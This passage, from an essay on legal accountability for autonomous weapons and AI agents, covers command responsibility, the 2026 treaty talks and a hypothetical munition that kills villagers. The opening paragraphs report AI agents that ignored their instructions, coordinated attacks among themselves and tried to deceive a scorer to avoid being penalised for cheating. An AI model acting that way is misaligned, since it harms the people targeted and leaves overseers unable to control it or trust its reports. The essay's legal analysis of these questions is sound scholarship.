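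Organisations answered for what the agents had done, and nobody suggested that the agents themselves should. Wijk and colleagues tried to find out what the agents had been told, why they joined, who coordinated them and whether they tried to conceal anything. A court would ask much the same about a private and his friends who had killed prisoners, but not about a missile. OpenAI, however, used the answers as an engineer would, to change how it trains and confines its models.

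### Subordinates or more dangerous tools

Even if these agents can break rules, as the condition requires, that alone doesn't make them subordinates. They could not commit a crime under the Rome Statute, which applies to natural persons, and their relationship with OpenAI was a poor example of effective control.

The company had many of the powers on the *Bemba* list, including the power to instruct the agents, investigate them, withdraw them and shut them down. But for over a week it did not know that they were attacking someone, and almost all the agents that found the message board at the height of the attack ignored their instructions. The best evidence that these agents can violate a rule is therefore also evidence, by the *Bemba* judges' standard, that nobody was in command of them.

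Armies have the same difficulty with soldiers, and deal with it by getting to know them, teaching them the law and punishing those who break it. So far, the agents have responded to the threat of punishment by trying to deceive the scorer, which they expected to fail them for cheating. Human criminals also try to deceive those who might punish them, but most soldiers have some loyalty to the law or to their officers. The agents were loyal mainly to one another, and it isn't clear that they had any similar loyalty to the law or to the people in charge of them.

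For the moment, an agent that can knowingly break rules is probably best seen as a more dangerous tool. Its user has to guard against the faults of a weapon and some of the faults of a bad soldier, without the institutions that armies use to control soldiers. The danger is growing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models had no human guidance beyond their objective. The test did not measure whether they respect limits, and the network had no human defenders.

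Astra's requests for permission are the most promising sign that such agents could become more like subordinates. A captain who is unsure whether he may attack a village asks his colonel, who has to decide. When Astra asked, it got an automated message, so in practice it had no superior.

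## Who answers when the weapon is not a subordinate

An army that treats an autonomous weapon as a tool still has to decide which of its people answer for what the tool does. Under the US *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons, because an inanimate object "could not assume an 'obligation' in any event", as Spadaro quotes it. This is less obviously true of an AI agent that can write down the rule it is about to break than of a missile, but states choose whom their rules bind, and so far they have chosen people.

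### Rules that bind people

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies the same idea to autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 version, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Engineers must design the weapons so that the people in charge can use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, defining an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Devitt, 2023, *Meaningful Human Command*). The 2012 text had "a human operator". The change may only be tidier wording, but if an operator could be software, a duty on operators would not always fall on a person. The 2023 text may not last long, since the American memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision so that these weapons would "respect the chain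 of command". This presumably means that engineers must build weapons that stay within their orders, although the wording literally places the duty on the weapon.

The main international statement is a set of non-binding guiding principles that states agreed on in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) quote the relevant principles in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Armies must operate the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", and policymakers should not treat the technology as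 if it were a person. The principles are consistent with regarding the weapon as a tool, since soldiers also use rifles within a chain of command without the rifles being part of it.

### The treaty talks of 2026

States have argued for more than a decade about whether to add binding rules. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* reports that the latest group of government experts had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind it would be. Its drafts dealt with human judgement and control suited to the context of each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes complaints early in 2026 that the draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Traceability is important for deciding who answers, because investigators who cannot reconstruct why a weapon attacked may be unable to tell whether the order or the software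 was at fault.

WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

The treaty's Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on the 21st, after a night of negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states could have blocked the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds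 that Russian objections about procedure had forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

The states settled on a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but it is much less than the 163 states that backed a UN resolution in October had asked for.

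The main military powers had given little reason to expect more. In 2019 the American delegation complained that the phrase "meaningful human control" obscured the real problems, and said the aim should be machines that carry out the intentions of their commanders and operators. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous because China has sometimes supported a ban while its army automates as much as it can. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which uses such technology in its war with Russia, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

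These disputes are about what humans must do and whether the rules should be binding, but states seem to agree that the weapon itself bears no responsibility. Spadaro cites papers from Chile and Mexico, from France and Germany, and from China as evidence that states want to keep autonomous weapons within a human chain of command. But Bo and colleagues point out that the experts had spent much more time on what people must do before an attack than on who is held responsible afterward.

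### A munition that kills civilians twice

Suppose a captain orders a sergeant to launch a munition that circles over a road and attacks any tank it finds. In tests it hardly ever mistook another vehicle for a tank, but nobody tested it on tractors. It attacks a tractor pulling a trailer full of villagers fleeing the fighting and kills nine people. The captain, the sergeant and the colonel who commands them all read the report of the attack, but nobody investigates. A week later the captain orders another launch over the same road, the colonel allows it, and the second munition kills eleven people on another trailer.

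If Gaeta is right that the person who uses a weapon performs the attack, the captain and the sergeant attacked both trailers. Whether they are guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians then depends on their state of mind, which Marta Bo examines in a 2021 article. Her later report with Bruun and Boulanin explains that Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to act "wilfully" and the Rome Statute requires him to act "intentionally". Lawyers disagree about which states of mind these words cover.

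| The attacker's state of mind about harming civilians | Enough under Protocol I? | Enough under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to harm them | Yes | Yes |
| He is virtually certain that he will | Yes | Yes |
| He sees a serious risk and accepts it | Yes, according to the ICRC and several tribunal judgments | Disputed |
| He fails to see a risk he should have seen | No | No |

After the first strike, neither man is guilty of this crime, because they expected the munition to find tanks. Someone should perhaps have tested it on tractors, but failing to do so is at most negligence. Since neither has committed a crime, the colonel is not liable as their superior.

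Spadaro argues that a first failure like this puts both the operator and his superior on notice. If the sergeant launches the munition again with the state of mind the crime requires, the colonel is responsible for not preventing it. To avoid this, the colonel may have to order the unit to stop using the munition until it is fixed.

Someone who has been warned does not automatically have that state of mind. Under the Protocol, the captain and the sergeant are probably guilty of the second attack, because they knew of the risk and took it without doing anything to reduce it. It is less clear that the International Criminal Court could convict them, because its appeal judges have required virtual certainty about future events. If the munition attacks civilians on 2% of its flights, even a sergeant who knew this figure could not be virtually certain that the next flight would kill any civilians.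 Some lawyers think that accepting a risk, a state of mind known as *dolus eventualis*, can be enough under the Rome Statute. But Bo and colleagues describe this as covering a user who accepts a high probability of an unlawful attack, and 2% is not high.

If the unit launched the munition 200 times over a campaign, the chance of at least one more such attack would be about 98%, so whoever planned all 200 flights could be almost certain that civilians would die. A court might still refuse to consider the combined risk of the flights, because an army that fires enough ordinary shells can also be almost certain that one of them will hit civilians by mistake.

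The colonel is liable as a superior only if the captain or the sergeant committed a crime, which requires more than carelessness. Carelessness is enough for the colonel's own state of mind, since the test is whether he should have known about the crime.

Suppose the colonel had kept the first report to himself, and the others believed that the munition had hit a tank. If they launched it again in good faith, they would commit no crime, so the colonel would have no subordinate's crime to answer for. He would have behaved worse than if he had shared the report, but he would be harder to convict as a superior. Prosecutors could accuse him of attacking civilians through men who did not know they were doing so, but at the International Criminal Court they would generally have to prove that he intended to attack civilians. A military court could probably still punish him for neglecting his duty.

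### The engineers and the state

An engineer who deliberately programmed the munition to attack civilians could be guilty of a war crime. Spadaro notes that prosecutors would have to connect the engineer's work with the armed conflict and the deaths, which may be difficult if he wrote the code years earlier in peacetime. An engineer who merely forgot about tractors is not guilty of a war crime, because under the Rome Statute someone who helps with a crime must do so for the purpose of facilitating it.

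If the army sent the first report to the manufacturer and an engineer carelessly replied that everything was fine, the engineer would bear much more of the blame for the second strike, but that would probably be a matter for national law. It may also be hard to find the right engineer because, as Bo and colleagues point out, different teams and companies may have built a weapon's parts at different times and for different purposes.

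The state's responsibility does not depend on anyone's guilt. Article 57 of the Protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions. Failing to take them is not in itself an international crime, but it makes the state responsible. After the first strike, the state could argue that its army had done everything feasible and that the deaths were an accident. Lawyers have not settled when such an accident counts as a breach. After the second strike, that argument would be hard to take seriously, because the army knew about nine deaths and changed nothing.

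So after the second strike the state is clearly responsible, even if nobody goes to prison. That may not help the villagers much, because they usually cannot sue a foreign state over its military operations, and their own government may have other priorities in any negotiations.

### Accountability without a crime

The first strike kills nine people, but nobody has committed a war crime. James Kraska, a law professor at the US Naval War College, would rely on the army to hold its own officers to account. Spadaro describes Kraska's "command accountability" (2021) as broader than criminal responsibility because it includes administrative and other non-judicial measures. A general could, without proving a crime, remove the captain from command for using a munition that nobody had tested on the traffic along that road.

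Kraska concludes that AI weapons leave no accountability gap, since commanders always answer for the weapons they use. This is convincing only if answering to their own superiors is enough. The villagers may never learn what happened to the captain, and armies can be lenient with their officers. After Kafr Qasim, for example, the brigade commander paid a fine of ten cents.

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller tries to prevent such deaths by basing the design of weapons on commanders' duties. He defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. On this view, an army must design its weapons so that commanders can do at least three things.

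1. They can understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces.
2. They can limit when and where it operates.
3. They can find out why it did something unexpected.

Miller applies this to an imaginary anti-tank weapon that is slightly worse than a human at telling tanks from other vehicles. Its commander could use it only on roads far from towns, when few civilian cars are around, and set up roadblocks to keep people away. Closer to a town, she might need to list places it must not hit or have a human supervise it. If the enemy might jam the radio link, she should decide beforehand whether the weapon will stop attacking when it loses contact. If nobody can work out why the weapon made a mistake, she may have to restrict it severely or stop using it.

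These requirements are useful, and none of them depends on treating the weapon as a subordinate. Miller is less convincing on liability. He argues that an autonomous weapon's mistake is unforeseeable only the first time, so a commander who fails to investigate and keeps using it could be criminally liable. But even if a death was foreseeable, the commander may only have been negligent, and negligence is not enough to convict her of attacking civilians. The second mistake may also have a different cause. After engineers train the munition to recognise tractors, it may still mistake a combine harvester for a tank. And if the first mistake happened in another unit, or in an ally's army that kept it secret, the captain may never have received a warning.

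Devitt addresses weapons that act too fast for people to follow, as well as those so slow that people stop paying attention. She proposes that commanders work out an "advance control directive" before an operation, modeled on the advance care directive in which a patient states what treatment he wants if he later becomes unable to decide. Commanders would study the weapon in simulations, slowing down a cyber weapon's decisions or speeding up those of a surveillance submarine. They would then decide, with expert advice and without time pressure, what the weapon may do.

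An advance control directive would give investigators good evidence. If the captain had signed one that mentioned a risk to farm vehicles, prosecutors could use it to show that he knew about the risk. That might also tempt officers to write vague directives. The comparison with medicine is also weaker because the captain, unlike a patient deciding about his own body, makes decisions about other people, who have not agreed to anything. Nor can a directive cover a risk that nobody thought of, such as the tractor. Devitt presents the idea only as a method and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to be worked out for each weapon.

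These proposals do little for the families. Crootof's "War Torts" (2016) would do more by making states answer for serious violations of IHL that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no individual is criminally liable. It is modeled on tort law, under which a factory may have to pay for an injury even if nobody there committed a crime. If the state had to pay for both trailers, it would have a reason to test its munitions on tractors.

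This would work for the first trailer only if the state had to pay without proof of fault, since it is doubtful whether anyone broke a rule. Payment also doesn't express blame as a conviction does, and a rich state might treat it as a cost of using the weapon. States would have to agree to set up a court or commission to hear such claims, which seems unlikely while they cannot even agree to negotiate binding rules on the weapons.

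### Whether machines make the gap larger

In "Mind the Gap" (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that people would escape liability for what fully autonomous weapons did. This worry is about what courts can do, though philosophers raise a similar one about moral responsibility. Heller replies that the law already leaves such gaps. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle because he sincerely believes it is a tank has made a mistake, not committed a war crime. Nor is it a war crime if a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions. Heller thinks a gap is a reason for concern only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

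This seems right about the first trailer. If a helicopter pilot had mistaken it for a tank, a court would acquit him too. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer unpunished deaths. If soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and misidentify the target in 1% of them, they make 10 mistakes. If munitions have half that error rate but are so cheap that the army carries out 10,000 attacks, there will be 50 mistakes.

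The two cases also differ in what a court can find out. Prosecutors can ask the pilot what he saw, and may discover that he is lying and knew the target was a tractor. Nobody formed a belief about the trailer the munition hit, so prosecutors have no such lie to discover. Someone who wanted to kill villagers might even send a munition he knew was unreliable and call the result an accident.

Bo replied to Heller in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, 2025). Bo grants that an accountability gap already exists but does not see why anyone should accept it. Armies make many decisions about a target before an attack, and when civilians die, each person involved can blame someone else's part in the process. Calling the deaths a "mistake" may hide that the whole process was careless.

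Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because armies mostly use humans and machines together. The magazine +972 quoted a source who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Israeli system Lavender, mainly to check that it was a man. If he approved the wrong man, it would be hard to say whether the human or the machine had made the mistake. Bo adds that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so Heller's comparison has no reliable baseline.

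This last objection is good, but it also makes it impossible to show that machines enlarge the gap. Bo is more persuasive about who is likely to take the blame. After some aircraft accidents, investigators blamed the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. In the example, the sergeant would be a convenient culprit because he pressed the button, although the captain chose the road and the colonel ignored the report.

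Bo expects courts to focus more on failures to supervise and on whether people could foresee the risks. A rule against taking unjustified risks with civilians would clearly cover the second trailer. Courts would have to distinguish the captain from an artillery officer who accepts a small risk for a good military reason, but national courts already make similar judgments about reckless drivers and surgeons.

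### If a munition could be a subordinate

Most of these results would be the same if the rule-breaking condition were false and the munition could be a subordinate. The captain and the sergeant would answer for the second trailer because of what they knew. The engineers' liability would depend on what they intended, and the state would be responsible for its army's failure to take precautions. The colonel would still need to have someone investigate the first strike.

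Treating the munition as a subordinate would matter most for the colonel who hid the report. A court could then convict him as a superior, although his men were innocent, if the munition's attack counted as a crime without a guilty mind, as Buchan and Tsagourias think it does. Dropping the rule-breaking condition would not be enough, because the law would also have to recognise such a crime. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss adapting both command responsibility and the law on accessories to what they call AI-generated war crimes, so some lawyers still see this approach as promising.

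States could hold this colonel liable more simply by making it a crime to keep using a weapon without ordering an investigation after a credible report that it has killed civilians. The offence should also cover officers who deliberately avoid such reports, because otherwise some would stop asking what their munitions had hit.
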